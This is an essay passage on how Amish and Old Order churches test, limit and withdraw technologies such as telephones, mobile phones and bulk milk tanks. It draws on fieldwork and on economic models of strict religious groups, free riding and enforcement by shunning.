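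Their non-Amish neighbours saw much the same harm in the telephone. Umble reports that in the summer of 1906, a village newspaper ran articles and letters complaining about people who listened in, courted or swore on party lines. Local telephone directories often printed rules of good conduct. The non-Amish tried to improve people's manners, whereas the Amish took out the telephones. Amish leaders also objected that the telephone was unnecessary, tied members to outsiders and encouraged pride.

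Some members refused to give up their telephones. The Lancaster Amish lost about a fifth of their membership in a split that year, and today's Old Order Amish remember the telephone as a principal issue. The group that left, which later joined the Beachy Amish, put more weight on its objection to strict shunning. The dates support the group's account, because it had held its first separate service in September 1909 and accepted telephones only gradually after the split. The dispute over telephones probably made an existing quarrel worse, and it would be wrong to attribute the whole loss to their withdrawal.

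The withdrawal lasted in the home, where Miller found that Old Order churches still prohibited landlines a century later. Telephones came back elsewhere. Around 1940, one Lancaster member reportedly had a telephone in an outdoor toilet near his feed mill until the church disciplined him. By 1950, most Old Order districts let several families share a telephone if it stood away from their houses. Moses Smucker, who opened a harness shop in 1970, told Rheingold that telephones in businesses were not accepted then. More businesses installed them, the bishops did not stop them, and telephones became accepted through what he called "popular disobedience".

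The Old Order Mennonites of the same county decided differently. In 1905 their bishop, Jonas Martin, forbade members to own shares in telephone companies but did not make them give up their telephones. In 1907 the eldest and most conservative deacon in his district begged him to avoid a split, and Martin then allowed telephones for ordinary members but not for ministers. Umble describes both the Old Order Amish and the Mennonite group she studied as thriving today, so it is hard to argue that the Amish had to remove their telephones to survive, although doing so may have helped them keep more of their habit of visiting.

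### Credit cards

Kelly is the only source for the credit card trial. A few Amish people got cards, presumably for their businesses at first. The bishops noticed that some cardholders were overspending and paying crippling interest. Farmers fell into debt, and their relatives had to help them recover. After a trial period the elders ruled against the cards.

The Technium does not say where or when this happened, or how many people held cards. It may describe one settlement, or several that came to the same view. Rheingold offers slight support. A mobile phone dealer in the Lancaster area told him that customers normally needed a credit card to open an account but that the Amish paid in cash, though they might have done so without any ruling.

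If Kelly is right, credit cards were well suited to a trial. Debt can be measured, and an indebted farmer cannot hide it for long from the relatives who have to rescue him. The people judging the cards also belonged to the community that was paying for the damage. Withdrawing the cards should be fairly easy, at least once a family has paid off the balance, because it can give up a card without rebuilding its house or losing its trade. But a card is as easy to hide as a phone, and Kelly does not report how many members obeyed.

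### Mobile phones

The dealer who spoke to Rheingold had sold mobile phones since about 1987, and within a year he had his first Amish customer, the owner of a painting business. The customer's bishop did not allow him a mobile phone of his own, but let him buy one for his foreman to use in the company truck.

Kelly offers a similar story as an anecdote. Two ministers who worked as contractors were the first to ask for mobile phones. Their bishops were reluctant and suggested keeping the phones in the vans of the drivers who took the ministers to work. A van would then serve the same purpose as the shared telephone at the end of a lane. The community watched the contractors, and when things seemed to go well, other members got phones. If the story is true, the first people to try the phones were also church leaders, whose example would have been awkward to condemn later.

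A phone in a van is easy to supervise because the non-Amish driver knows who uses it and the workers hear one another's calls. But a mobile phone can also be carried out of the van. By 1998, when Rheingold visited Lancaster County, the dealer had sold hundreds of phones to Amish and Mennonite customers. Some left their phones overnight with a non-Amish neighbour to be charged. Umble told Rheingold that people could once see who was using what from the telephone and power lines, but that they couldn't with mobile phones. Rheingold thought it safe to predict that the bishops would rule against personal use. About ten years later, Kelly found that they still hadn't decided.

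Members had meanwhile gone ahead and used mobile phones. Peaceful Societies (2007) summarises interviews that a Lancaster newspaper carried out that April. The bishops strongly disapproved of mobile phones but did not know who owned them. A harness maker had given up his wired phone and used his mobile constantly at work and at home. Members had also relied heavily on phones to share news and support one another after a gunman attacked an Amish school at Nickel Mines in October 2006. The watchers had to weigh this real benefit too.

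A spokesman for some of the bishops expected young people to give up their phones when they joined the church, as they had long done with cars. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a baptised member can hide a phone much more easily than a car.

Once mobile phones could access the internet, the churches had to reconsider them. Supporters said a mobile was still a business tool, used away from home and shared on building sites, much like the landlines churches already allowed. Critics, including some businesspeople, replied that the internet made it a different kind of device. Nolt thinks most of the Amish world would gradually have accepted mobile phones if they had remained only phones. The original trial could not have settled whether to allow phones with internet access, because the contractors in the vans had tested phones that only made calls.

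Evidence from an early version of a machine can also understate how well later versions work. The Lancaster Amish barred tractors from fieldwork when tractors were large and clumsy, arguing that they packed down the soil and could not reach the corners of a field. By 1940 most of these objections no longer applied to smaller tractors, but the rule remained.

Churches differed on mobile phones. In 2011 the Maryland districts that Miller knew best strictly prohibited them, while some progressive districts in northern Indiana allowed them for business. A New Order bishop told Miller that his congregations were thinking of banning phones with video and internet access. They were already discouraging young people from texting, partly because it might weaken their German.

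Withdrawal has had mixed results. Some districts persuaded members to give up their phones, usually by allowing a substitute. But Ems, who began her fieldwork in 2012, repeatedly met people who owned a mobile phone even though their church forbade it. She sees this as members adapting tools to their needs after talking with others. Her interpretation fits one minister she knew, who had a smartphone and a Facebook account and asked people to hold him accountable, but it doesn't fit members who hide their phones. MAP Ministry's *Amish Connect with MAP Using Smartphones* (2024) reports that many people secretly have smartphones in communities that forbid them. The ministry helps people who leave the Amish, so it hears disproportionately from those unhappy with the rules.

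Other families do without a mobile phone. The Star's *What we can learn from the Amish about life without a mobile phone* (2025) describes the Riehls, who use a portable landline phone instead, although their farm gets a mobile signal. In upstate New York, members of the very strict Swartzentruber churches will not speak into any phone, and ask outsiders to make calls for them.

### What it is worth to find out first

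In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the development of natural areas to show why it can be better to wait before doing something irreversible. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still build there next year, when it may know more, but if it builds now, it cannot act on what it learns later. Keeping the choice open therefore has value, even to a decision-maker who does not mind risk.

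A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a technology brings a community either a benefit of 10 a year, with probability 0.6, or a harm of 20 a year, with probability 0.4, and one year of use would show which. The average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2 a year, so a community that had to decide today for the next ten years should refuse it.

A community that can decide again after one year will keep the technology only if it turns out well. The remaining nine years are then worth an average of 0.6 × 9 × 10, or 54. The table compares the choices.

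| Choice | First year | Next nine years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt with no way back | −2 | −18 | −20 |
| Everyone tries it for a year | −2 | 54 | 52 |
| A tenth of members try it for a year | −0.2 | 54 | 53.8 |
| Watch outsiders for a year | 0 | 54 | 54 |

Being able to stop is worth 72, the difference between −20 and 52. Having someone else go first adds at most another 2. If the probability of a benefit is above two-thirds, trying the technology is better than watching, because the first year of use is worth having on average. A community that watched for five years instead of one would get 30 instead of 54, because it would miss more good years.

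The gain of 72 from being able to withdraw a technology disappears if members cannot stop using it, because a trial by everyone is then the same as permanent adoption, which is worth −20. If only the first tenth of members try it and cannot stop, the total is still 46.6, because the others don't adopt a harmful technology. But if everyone copies the first tenth whatever the result, the total falls to −18.2. Hidden phones remove only part of the gain. If everyone tries a harmful technology and half of them secretly keep it, the trial is worth 16 instead of 52.

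A trial is also worth less if the technology does harm from the start but nobody can recognise it for several years. In the example, a trial by everyone is worth 20 if recognising the harm takes five years, and nothing if it takes seven and a half. A community that takes one year without visible harm as proof of safety and then adopts the technology permanently does far worse, with a total of −18.2 even if only a tenth of its members tried it first. About ten years passed between the first Amish telephones in Lancaster County and the decision to remove them, which is as long as the whole period in the example. Still, a church that expects to last for generations has longer to benefit from what it learns.

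If nobody else tries the technology first, the community learns nothing from a year of watching. It faces the same odds as before and should still refuse, so watching is worth 0 instead of 54. It could ask a tenth of its members to try the technology, and would lose only 0.2, as long as they can stop and the harm is visible in a trial that small.

Outsiders' experience may also be a poor guide, even when they try a technology first. If it predicts the Amish result only four times in five, and the community then sticks to its decision, a year of watching is worth 28.8. A trial among the community's own members could be worth more, though a few of them would bear the risk.

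The calculation adds up gains and losses but doesn't account for who bears them. Ivan volunteers for his trial and answers to the people around him. Wetmore gave Quartz the example of Elaine Herzberg, who was killed by a self-driving Uber test car less than a mile from where he was speaking in Arizona. He accepts that someone has to test such cars on city streets, but he objects that local people had no chance to decide where and when the company would do it.

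## Allowing a technology with conditions

After watching a technology in use, a church often permits it in a limited form. Nolt finds that Amish churches see the main danger of technology as its power to make people self-reliant and independent of one another. A good condition therefore keeps most of the benefit and reduces this independence. Churches set limits on who owns a machine, where members use it, what powers it and what it can do.

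### Using without owning

The hired car is the best-known case, and Nolt describes similar arrangements in business. A shopkeeper may rent a building with electric lights even though she would not install them in her own home. A company may operate well outside the *Ordnung* if non-Amish partners hold 51 percent of it, because the Amish partner has given up control.

Some businesses have applied the same rule to computers. In *Critical Making*, Ems describes a minister she calls Noah, who part-owned a construction company in Indiana. The company lost $200,000 because it didn't track its stock properly and was underpricing its goods. The owners first installed a computer without internet access, and later wanted a connection. Noah could not lead that change, since ministers have to set an example, so a partner called Dan bought the equipment. Then Dan's father, a bishop who also worked there,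 told them they couldn't keep going like that. With a handshake, the partners gave all the computers and software to an outside supplier with a Mennonite background. The computers stayed on the employees' desks.

Another firm, which sells used machinery, moved its auctions online, and the owner's church objected. The owner brought in two non-Amish co-owners, and the church approved. The new partners come to a planning meeting about once a month. The Amish owner and his staff still run the online sales, which bring in about $1.9 million a year.

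These arrangements restrict people much less than the hired car does. For every car journey, the passenger has to make a phone call and pay a fare, and the driver knows where the passenger went. Noah's staff can use the supplier's computers all day without extra effort. The supplier could in theory take them back, but Noah doesn't expect that, because the supplier wants the company to do well. Noah found the arrangement cumbersome and perhaps a bit silly, and told Ems that he felt guilty about using the technology. Ems offered a generous explanation, asking whether the guilt might be the purpose, since it reminded him of his values every day. Noah agreed that it might be.

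Paying a go-between is closer to hiring a driver. Ems interviewed the non-Amish owner of a print shop that sends emails for Amish businesses. One customer repairs engines, and his parts dealers no longer accept orders by fax. He faxes each order to the print shop, and the staff place it online for a small fee.

### Limits by place

Amish schools have the strictest limits. Nolt writes that the only technology in most of them is a clock, a heating stove and a hand pump for water. Homes have the next strictest, because children grow up there and the congregation meets there for worship, weddings and funerals. The rules are looser in barns and shops, and looser still on distant building sites. A church may forbid a woodworker to use power tools in a shop at his home but let a contractor use them to build houses for outsiders. Many Amish farmers use a tractor to power equipment at the barn but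 work the fields with horses, according to Amish America's *Kentucky Amish Tractor Use*.

So the limits are strictest where families gather and loosest where Amish workers compete with outsiders. They still make it harder to do business. Nolt quotes shop advertisements that list the best time to call as 6:30 to 7:00 a.m., when the owner stands beside an outdoor telephone. At other times, customers reach an answering service.

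What a church allows can also depend on a member's occupation. For *Performing Amish Agrarianism*, Welk-Joerger (2021) rode with a feed company's salesmen to 84 Amish dairy farms. One farmer complained that lumber companies could use computerised cutting machines with little controversy, while a neighbour had got into trouble over a feed-mixing wagon. Welk-Joerger argues that churches hold farmers to a stricter standard because farming stands for the traditional Amish life.

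### Limits by power source

Members who don't use the grid have to arrange power for each machine. In *Amish Workarounds*, Ems (2014) describes a visit to a bishop she calls Leon. A diesel generator in a small shack ran the fluorescent lights and modern power tools in his large furniture workshop, and a smaller one at home ran his washing machine and wells. Leon thought electricity that was not always available let people get their work done while keeping television, radio and the internet out of the house.

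A generator could run a television, so this limit depends on the owner's restraint, helped by the trouble and cost of starting an engine. Compressed air is a firmer limit because it can't run a television. The Amish don't always give up performance by using it, either. MIT Technology Review reports that their compressed-air and hydraulic devices often use less energy than conventional electric motors.

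### Taking functions out

A church can also accept a machine after someone has rebuilt it to do less. Ems, a media scholar at Butler University, studied several such machines during three years of fieldwork in Indiana and interviewed about thirty Amish business and church leaders. The table lists three of these machines with two older examples from farming.

| Technology | Feared effect | What members give up | Inconvenience they accept |
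|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box phone | Secret affairs and pornography | Texting, internet access and private calls | A bulky phone that a whole crew shares |
| Classic Word Processor | Worldly influence and amusements | Internet, email, games, music and added programs | Sending documents some other way |
| Email by fax | Unfiltered internet near the home | Web access and private messages | Slow exchanges and poor images |
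| Steel-wheeled tractor | Members driving tractors like cars | Fast, comfortable road travel | Noise and jolting |
| Bulk milk tank | Dependence on the grid and business on Sunday | Mains power and Sunday collection | Running a generator and storing more milk |

The black-box phone began as a compromise in a settlement where about 100 building crews left for work every day. The crews needed to make calls, but several ministers wanted members to give up the mobile phones many already had. They settled on a landline telephone connected to a wireless box, much like those other districts allow, and powered from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. Joe, a business owner, showed Ems one in a plywood case. Anyone nearby can hear the call. Amish America's *The Amish "Black Box" Phone* reports that growing numbers of Amish around the country use one daily.

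Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite with a machine shop near Ephrata, Pennsylvania, designed the Classic Word Processor after other companies stopped making word processors. He met businesspeople to find out what they needed, which was spreadsheets above all. He started with free software and removed features such as an address book that linked to an email program. He then locked the machine so that owners could not add anything. Since they could not install a printer driver later, he included 600. The machine sold for $798.

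In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* (2026), Hoover says that fifty home computers would be fifty different systems, and that his children would find uses for one that he knew nothing about. He wanted all units of the Classic, the computer he sells, to be exactly alike. A bishop who has examined one therefore knows what the others can do, which isn't true of ordinary computers. Hoover guesses that he sells 400 a year.

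A service called PcFreeMail lets customers send and receive email by fax. The customer writes an email address at the top of a page and faxes it to the service, which sends it on as an email. Replies print on the customer's fax machine, where anyone in the office can read them. A furniture maker called Daniel used it because his dealers had moved their ordering online. The faxes were too coarse for detailed drawings, so he put a printer in his office that the dealers could print to from their own computers. This got him the drawings without giving him a way to browse the internet.

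Steel wheels make a tractor slow and uncomfortable on the road but leave it useful on the farm. Amish America's *Wheels of steel (and destruction), and an Amish burglary video* notes that people use the horse and buggy less in a few communities that allow rubber tyres. This supports the churches' fear, although communities that chose rubber tyres may already have cared less about buggies. Steel wheels also tear up road surfaces, so the condition partly burdens outsiders. Some churches apply the same idea to threshers. The Technium describes diesel engines that drive the threshing machinery but not the wheels, so horses have to pull the machine.

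### The milk-tank bargain

Some conditions require outsiders to cooperate. From the mid-twentieth century, health rules for Grade A milk, the kind people drink, required farmers to cool it in refrigerated bulk tanks. Farmers who refused had to find a buyer for Grade B milk, usually a cheese plant. The Amish of Lancaster County adopted bulk tanks in the late 1960s, according to Amish America's *Amish Milk Cans (Old-Fashioned)*.

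Both sides compromised. Farmers installed the tanks but did not connect them to the grid, and the dairies did not collect milk on Sundays. In large settlements the truck often comes late on Saturday night or very early on Monday. Skipping Sunday is awkward because cows give milk every day and many Amish tanks are too small to hold it for long. A milk-truck driver's wife told Amish America that some Amish farms let her husband collect on Sundays, occasionally while the congregation is singing in a nearby barn. They reason that the driver does all the work and that no money changes hands.

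Stricter churches kept their milk cans and took the lower price. They depend on buyers who still accept cans, and those buyers can disappear. For *Vanishing creameries in rural Minnesota noted*, Steil (1993) visited one of the last two creameries in the state that still accepted cans. One Swartzentruber group in New York found another way to use bulk tanks. The milk cooperatives owned the tanks and kept them away from the farms, and farmers brought their cans by horse and wagon. The bishop approvingly called this a "step backwards" because milk trucks would no longer drive into the settlement.

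Nurse's *Regulating the Old Orders* describes how Ontario's milk marketing board made bulk tanks compulsory from 31 October 1977. Amish and some Mennonite farmers, whose churches rejected electricity, asked to keep selling milk in cans to any plant that would take it. The board replied that tanks kept bacteria down and made transport cheaper. It refused an exemption, even though newspapers sympathised with the farmers and the provincial human rights commission investigated. The Toronto Star reported that seven Amish farmers had already moved their families from Waterloo County to Pennsylvania.

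The board had little to lose, since less than 6 percent of Ontario's milk still came in cans in 1976. In Pennsylvania the Amish now run about a quarter of the dairy farms, so a dairy that refused to deal with them would have trouble finding milk. That may be why the Pennsylvania Amish got their terms and the Ontario farmers did not. The Ontario farmers were also asking for more, because they wanted to do without the tanks altogether.

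### Why it helps to separate functions

The districts that replaced mobiles with wireless home phones could agree because they judged calls and the internet separately. When a church needs near-consensus and judges a device as a whole, members who object to any one function can block the entire device.

Suppose in a district of 100 members, 95 would accept calls from building sites, 40 would accept texting and 10 would accept the internet. If members vote for a smartphone only if they accept everything it does, it can get at most 10 votes. A phone that only makes calls would get 95 without anyone changing their mind. The builders don't have to wait for the members to agree about the internet.

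Some real members would be less strict and would accept the internet in order to have the calls. A useful function can then bring in an unwelcome one. Mobile phones, for example, spread before they could open web pages, and later brought the internet with them. Separating the functions also prevents this.

Building a limit into the device also makes the rule easier to check. A church that allows smartphones only for calls has to trust every owner to follow the rule, whereas anyone can see that a black-box phone has no web browser. Leon told Ems that his church would have no problem with a plain mobile phone for work, but that a smartphone with a camera would be "more of a toy and less of a tool for work".

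Ordinary manufacturers have little reason to make the reduced version. The Amish can buy one because people like Hoover build for them and advertise in a trade paper, *The Plain Communities Business Exchange*. In her 2014 article, Ems warned that limiting the device itself works well for things with few functions but might need revising as devices do more. She thought churches would then have to rely more on training and on members' example. A general-purpose AI model is an extreme case of this problem because it can write a letter, a program or a medical opinion through the same text box.

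### How conditions wear away

Some districts let businesses run adding machines and similar equipment from an inverter, which converts current from a battery or diesel generator into the kind household appliances use. Peaceful Societies notes in its summary of Wetmore's article that the same current could power a television or a computer. Once a shop has an inverter, keeping televisions out depends entirely on members following the rules.

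Amish use of solar power has grown in small steps. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amish turn to solar power for electricity* (2008), a hardware-store owner named Esh recalls that people once frowned on it, "but now they see it as a necessity". For fifteen years he had used solar panels to run a cash register and a key-cutting machine. Then he bought a paint mixer that needed a lot of energy, and replaced his four small panels with six larger ones. A church that had accepted the cash register would have found it hard to say which later purchase went too far.

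Workshop power also reaches the house. A reader of Amish America's *5 Surprising Items Found in Amish Homes* visited a family whose generator ran the dairy equipment and some things indoors, and whose daughters had an electronic keyboard. Telephones had earlier been kept at the end of the lane, but in another home Ems saw a phone charger on top of a car battery beside a couple's bed. She did not know how common this was.

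Sellers can undo a condition by offering a little more than their competitors. By 2014 Deskmate was advertising word processors that ran Windows, one of which appeared to be a tablet. An advertisement for the Classic that year had dropped the list of missing functions and praised its "recognizable non-computer appearance". Hoover says some communities banned his machine, but more often they grew dissatisfied because he would not add programs. They made their own machines and "eventually drifted into the internet world". Yet he also says his is about the only one of these products still going. He credits his refusal to change it, so some buyers evidently want a supplier who won't add features.

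Members can also combine permitted parts into something that does the job of a forbidden machine. Welk-Joerger describes a dairyman, Eli, whose church did not allow electric feed mixers. He set up a hydraulic wagon that mixed the feed just as well, using only parts the church had already approved. A minister complained. The bishop could not decide and put the question to the members, and only the minister voted against the wagon. Eli kept it but built a shed over it to hide it from passers-by. The vote is consistent with the claim that it takes at least two objectors to block a change, though it is only one case.

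### Hypocrisy or negotiated use

Ems kept finding forbidden mobile phones, which she grants an outsider might see as hypocrisy. She thinks members have discussed their choices with their families and churches, although the results never become part of the *Ordnung*. Noah, the minister with the smartphone and the Facebook account, told her that how you use a technology matters more than whether you use it.

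Ems also found informal limits on what members do. Leaders teach what they consider proper use, and members model new arrangements on old ones, such as the hired car, and treat restraint as part of being Amish. The dispute over Noah's office computers partly supports this finding. The partners changed the arrangement after a bishop objected, even if they changed little about how they worked.

Hoover is more critical. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the Amish of Lancaster County had "found loopholes" that let them have smartphones, and that he expected a big split over it. Hoover is a Mennonite and sells an alternative to ordinary computers, so he is not neutral, but he has dealt with Amish customers for two decades.

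Some of Ems's observations fit his view as well as hers. Noah's company kept its computers out of customers' sight, and other people with computers at work or at home usually hid them too. Ems suggests that they did so out of respect for tradition or fear of being noticed. On one of the farms Welk-Joerger describes, fear seems the better explanation. A farmer called Jonas was supposed to fork manure by hand. When a feed salesman found him moving it with a small motorised loader, Jonas leapt nervously from the seat. He would have had no reason to jump if he had already reached an understanding with his church.

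The people Ems interviewed were also likely to favour her interpretation, because they were business and church leaders, who benefit from flexible rules or help to make them. In *Lindsay Ems, Virtually Amish*, a review of the book based on the research, White (2023) regrets the lack of women and young people among them. One man may have had a large influence. In the 2014 article, a businessman called Amos introduced Ems to the other four men she interviewed. He had lost $200,000 in the same way as Noah, so they are probably the same person, a minister who described himself as a "technology buff".

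Each interpretation is probably right about some people. Noah was open about his phone, so others could object and he could answer them. When a member hides a phone, the church learns nothing from that person's experience, even if the phone has done no harm and the rule against it ought to change.

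## How the rules are enforced and why members accept them

Jonas, the farmer who jumped from his loader when a salesman caught him, had promised at baptism to keep the rules of his church. A teenager who owns a phone before baptism breaks no promise. After baptism, the phone is a matter for the congregation, and if he keeps it, the penalties can increase step by step until even his parents are not allowed to eat with him.

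### From a private warning to shunning

The steps follow Matthew 18, the chapter at the centre of the council-meeting sermon. In it, Jesus tells a believer with a complaint against another to raise it in private, then to return with one or two others if that fails, and finally to tell the church. If the offender won't listen to the church either, the members are to treat him as an outsider. In an Amish district, ministers usually make the visit. A member who admits the fault and gets rid of the machine can often settle the matter during the visit, while one who doesn't may have to confess in front of the other members.

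*Religion and the Family* (2016), a working paper by the economist James Choy on the Amish of Holmes County, describes the later steps. For less serious offences the church shuns a member for two to six weeks. Someone who keeps breaking the rules, or shows no remorse, may be shunned indefinitely. Members may give a shunned person things, such as dinner, but may not eat with him or accept gifts from him. Other districts in the same affiliation hear about the shunning and observe it too, so he can't escape it by moving to one of them.

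Even shunning without a time limit ends if the offender gives up the machine, repents and confesses before the congregation, whereas a fine must be paid or a prison sentence served whatever the offender does next.

Churches disagree most about people whose only offence is leaving. The Andy Weaver churches shun anyone who leaves until he returns, in principle even if he has joined a more relaxed Amish church. Old Order districts in Holmes County decide case by case. They rarely shun people who move to another Amish affiliation and usually don't shun those who become Mennonites, but they are more likely to shun someone who joins another denomination or becomes an atheist. New Order churches don't shun a former member who joins a "Bible-believing church", and many of their members would like to abandon shunning. Choy thinks these differences matter more to the Amish than differences over machines.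 The Lancaster churches allow refrigerators and milking machines and the Andy Weaver churches forbid both, but the two are in fellowship because they agree about shunning.

Members often shun less strictly at home than in public. One Amish woman with relatives under the ban told Kraybill that it might separate them socially but "could never sever the cord of love". A man who had left the Swartzentruber Amish told other researchers that his brothers would shun somebody in front of the whole family but not in private. Choy concludes that many Amish people don't want to punish their relatives and do it because other members are watching. If so, a church needs to see who shuns as well as who breaks the rules.

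### Rules that neighbours can check

A church has no inspectors, so it can discipline only what members happen to notice. They can easily see cars and power lines from the road, but much of what a church cares about is harder to see. Choy points out that the community can see whether a young man has left the church but not how well he looks after his parents. A church that cares about how members treat their parents may therefore end up making rules about visible things, such as tractors.

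Plain dress lets strangers help monitor members. Carvalho (2018), in *Religious Clubs*, a review of the economics of religion, gives the example of Muslim women who wear a veil to work or university. Strangers expect a veiled woman to keep religious rules, and she would look out of place in a bar. Wearing the veil therefore commits her to those rules even where nobody from her community can see her. An Amish man's hat and beard presumably have a similar effect in a car showroom. They don't help enforce rules against a phone in his pocket, because neither strangers nor neighbours can see it.

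### Iannaccone's club-good model

Punishment may explain why members obey an inconvenient rule, but not why a congregation would want one. In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone treated religion as a club good, a benefit that only members enjoy and that grows with what they put in. Members are then tempted to free ride, taking the benefit and leaving the work to others. Iannaccone argued that strange clothes and apparently wasteful prohibitions can reduce free riding and leave members better off, even members who are perfectly rational and have no special religious motives.

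Carvalho uses the Summer of Love to illustrate the problem. In 1967 students settled in San Francisco's Haight-Ashbury district and gave away food, clothing and medical care. The next year they came back, along with other people who wanted the free food and rent but did not share their ideals, and the movement collapsed.

A demanding rule can reduce free riding by screening out people who would take without giving, because they decide that membership isn't worth the sacrifice. It can also work by substitution, in which members shift some of their time to the group because the church has made time spent outside it less rewarding. Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008) summarizes the advice for churches as "fish or cut bait".

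In a small example of substitution, ten members have ten hours each. An hour given to the group yields 0.3 for every member, including the giver, or 3 in total. An hour spent outside yields 1, all for the person who spends it. Each member gets more for himself by spending an hour outside, so all ten spend their time there and end up with 10 each. If they had all given their time to the group, they would have had 100 × 0.3, or 30 each.

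If the church now forbids something that makes outside hours productive, such as the car, an outside hour yields only 0.2. Group work yields each member more than that, so everyone joins the group work and gets 30. Although the prohibition itself produces nothing, each member ends up with three times as much as without it.

Suppose a new technology then doubles the value of outside hours, with or without the rule.

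| Situation | An outside hour pays | Where members spend their time | Each member gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 | Outside | 10 |
| Prohibition | 0.2 | In the group | 30 |
| New technology, same prohibition | 0.4 | Outside | 4 |
| New technology, no rule | 2 | Outside | 20 |
| New technology, stricter prohibition | Less than 0.3 | In the group | 30 |

The old rule is now worse than having no rule, because members still lose part of the value of their outside hours but no longer get the benefits of the group. To bring them back, the church has to take away more than 85 percent of the value of an outside hour, up from 70 percent before. If an outside hour became worth more than 3, the church could not justify any such rule on these grounds, since a member would gain more from an hour outside than all ten together gain from an hour in the group. A rule that a church has kept unchanged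 for decades can therefore stop working because outside hours have become more valuable.

Carvalho and Mark Koyama developed a version of the model in which members can give money as well as time. When outside wages are high, the group may do better to relax its rules, rather than tighten them, and live on donations. In other conditions, better outside opportunities lead to stricter groups. The two economists apply this to Jewish communities in nineteenth-century Europe after emancipation opened the wider economy to them. A liberal Reform movement emerged in Germany, while in Eastern Europe ultra-Orthodox Judaism became stricter and more isolated than traditional Judaism had been.

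The ten members in the example are all alike, so the prohibition has nobody to screen out. It would screen out an eleventh person whose outside hours are worth 4 each. If the prohibition bound only the original ten, he would join, give no time, and collect 30 from their work on top of the 40 from his outside hours. If it also cut his outside hours to a fifth of their value, he would get 30 + 8, or 38, as a member who gave no time, and less if he gave his time. He would get 40 by staying away, so he wouldn't join. In this arithmetic an idle newcomer doesn't reduce what the others get, but in a real group he would eat some of their food, and Carvalho adds that his lack of faith spreads to other members.

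Screening is never perfect. Choy reports that the Shakers, a communal offshoot of the Quakers, complained about "winter Shakers" who came for food and shelter, even though the group required celibacy.

With the same numbers, a member who uses a concealed device to restore his outside hours to their full value of 1 gets 27 from the group and 10 from outside, 7 more than he would get by complying. Each of the other nine gets 27 instead of 30. If half the members cheat, the honest ones get 15 and the cheats get 25, so even the cheats are worse off than when everyone complied. Suppose a member who is caught and shunned loses 14. That deters him if the church has a better than even chance of catching him. If the device fits in a pocket and the chance falls to one in twenty, he would have to lose more than 140 to be deterred.

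A church can hardly make shunning harsher, but it can insist on devices that are hard to hide. The bulk of the black-box phone is useful for that reason.

### Testing the model on strangers

Real churches are a poor place to test the model, since people may join a strict one simply because they like strictness. Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013) tested it without religion in *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs*. They paid students at George Mason University to play a game in groups of four. Each student got ten tokens. In the ordinary version, a token kept in a private account earned its owner 1 experimental dollar, while a token put in the group account earned each of the four members 0.40. Each student therefore earned the most by keeping all ten tokens, even though the group earned the most when everyone contributed all of theirs.

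In the other version, students first chose how much of their private earnings to sacrifice by picking a return from 0.95 down to 0.55 for each private token. The experimenters ranked the students by their choices, grouped the four highest, then the next four, and so on, and set each group's private return at the average of its members' choices. The sacrificed money went to nobody. Even at 0.55, a private token paid its owner more than the 0.40 from the group account, so a selfish player would still give nothing to the group. The experiment was therefore a harder test than the example above, where the prohibition makes group work the better choice for each member.

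Of the 120 students in the main sessions, 69 chose the smallest sacrifice available in their first round of this version. Students in groups with a larger sacrifice gave much more. Those who had already played the ordinary version gave 3.75 tokens on average, compared with 1.34 in the other groups. Among students who had not played it, the averages were 4.89 and 2.50.

To see which kinds of students chose a sacrifice, the experimenters also asked students how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. They classed as free riders those who would give nothing or almost nothing, whatever the others gave. Free riders made up 9.1 percent of the members of the sacrifice groups and 40.6 percent of the members of the other groups. Twelve students had behaved as free riders in an ordinary round beforehand, and none of them chose a sacrifice. Of the 25 who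 had been willing to give more when others did, 14 chose one.

That is good evidence of screening, but students in high-sacrifice groups also had less to gain by keeping their tokens. So Aimone and colleagues ran three more sessions, with 40 students, in which they assigned the level of sacrifice at random. The table shows the average number of tokens students gave to the group.

| Sacrifice | Chosen, first round | Random, first round | Chosen, second round | Random, second round |
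|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7.00 | 4.06 | 7.25 | 4.38 |
| Medium | 3.59 | 2.67 | 2.96 | 4.17 |
| Smallest | 1.92 | 4.50 | 1.40 | 1.83 |

Students gave about three tokens more under a high sacrifice they had chosen than under one assigned at random. Screening probably explains most of this gap. The evidence for substitution is weaker. Students randomly assigned a high sacrifice gave no more than those assigned the smallest one in the first round, but over twice as much in the second. Each figure for random assignment comes from only three or four groups, so a couple of generous people could have changed it considerably.

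Average earnings were slightly higher in groups that sacrificed more, even after subtracting the sacrifice. A few free riders got into these groups, but joining would have left them better off only about half the time.

The experiment leaves out enforcement, the problem that troubles Amish churches most, because the experimenters cut the private returns themselves and nobody could hide a token. The groups were also made up of strangers and lasted only one round, so a student who regretted a choice lost at most about five dollars and didn't put any friendships at risk.

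Research on communes suggests that a sacrifice may need more than this to last. Carvalho cites a study by Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler, who found that nineteenth-century religious communes were stricter than secular ones and survived far longer. Amish America's *The Amish and the ‘Science of Religion’* reports Sosis's conclusion that rules demanding sacrifice sustain cooperation only if members also believe the rules are sanctified. The page's author finds this plausible for the Amish, and doubts that he would be as willing to go without a car if he didn't think it was what God wanted and good for his family. Both findings can be true, since students may accept a pointless sacrifice for one round even if people who must live with it for forty years want a reason.

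A 1972 Supreme Court ruling offers a way to look for screening and substitution among the Amish themselves. *Wisconsin v. Yoder* exempted them from state compulsory schooling laws, and their children now leave school at 14. The ruling could change what a child still at school would give up by joining the church, but it came too late to affect the schooling of adults. There would be screening if the ruling changed which young people joined, and substitution if people who would have joined anyway later worked fewer hours outside the home because they had less schooling. It is hard to tell who would have joined anyway. The ruling may also have made little difference in some places. Choy cites a survey of 812 Amish adults in Lancaster County in which Kraybill found nobody with more than eight years of school, and some of them had presumably grown up before the ruling.

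### Choy's rival account

Choy thinks that Amish rules chiefly help parents keep their children close. Parents want care and company from their grown children, and children hope to inherit. A parent could threaten to leave the farm only to a child who visits, but most parents are too fond of their children to carry out the threat, and the children know it. Choy mentions James Logan, a Pennsylvania Quaker who threatened to disinherit his son for writing home only once in a year, but soon afterwards assured him he would be welcome on his return.

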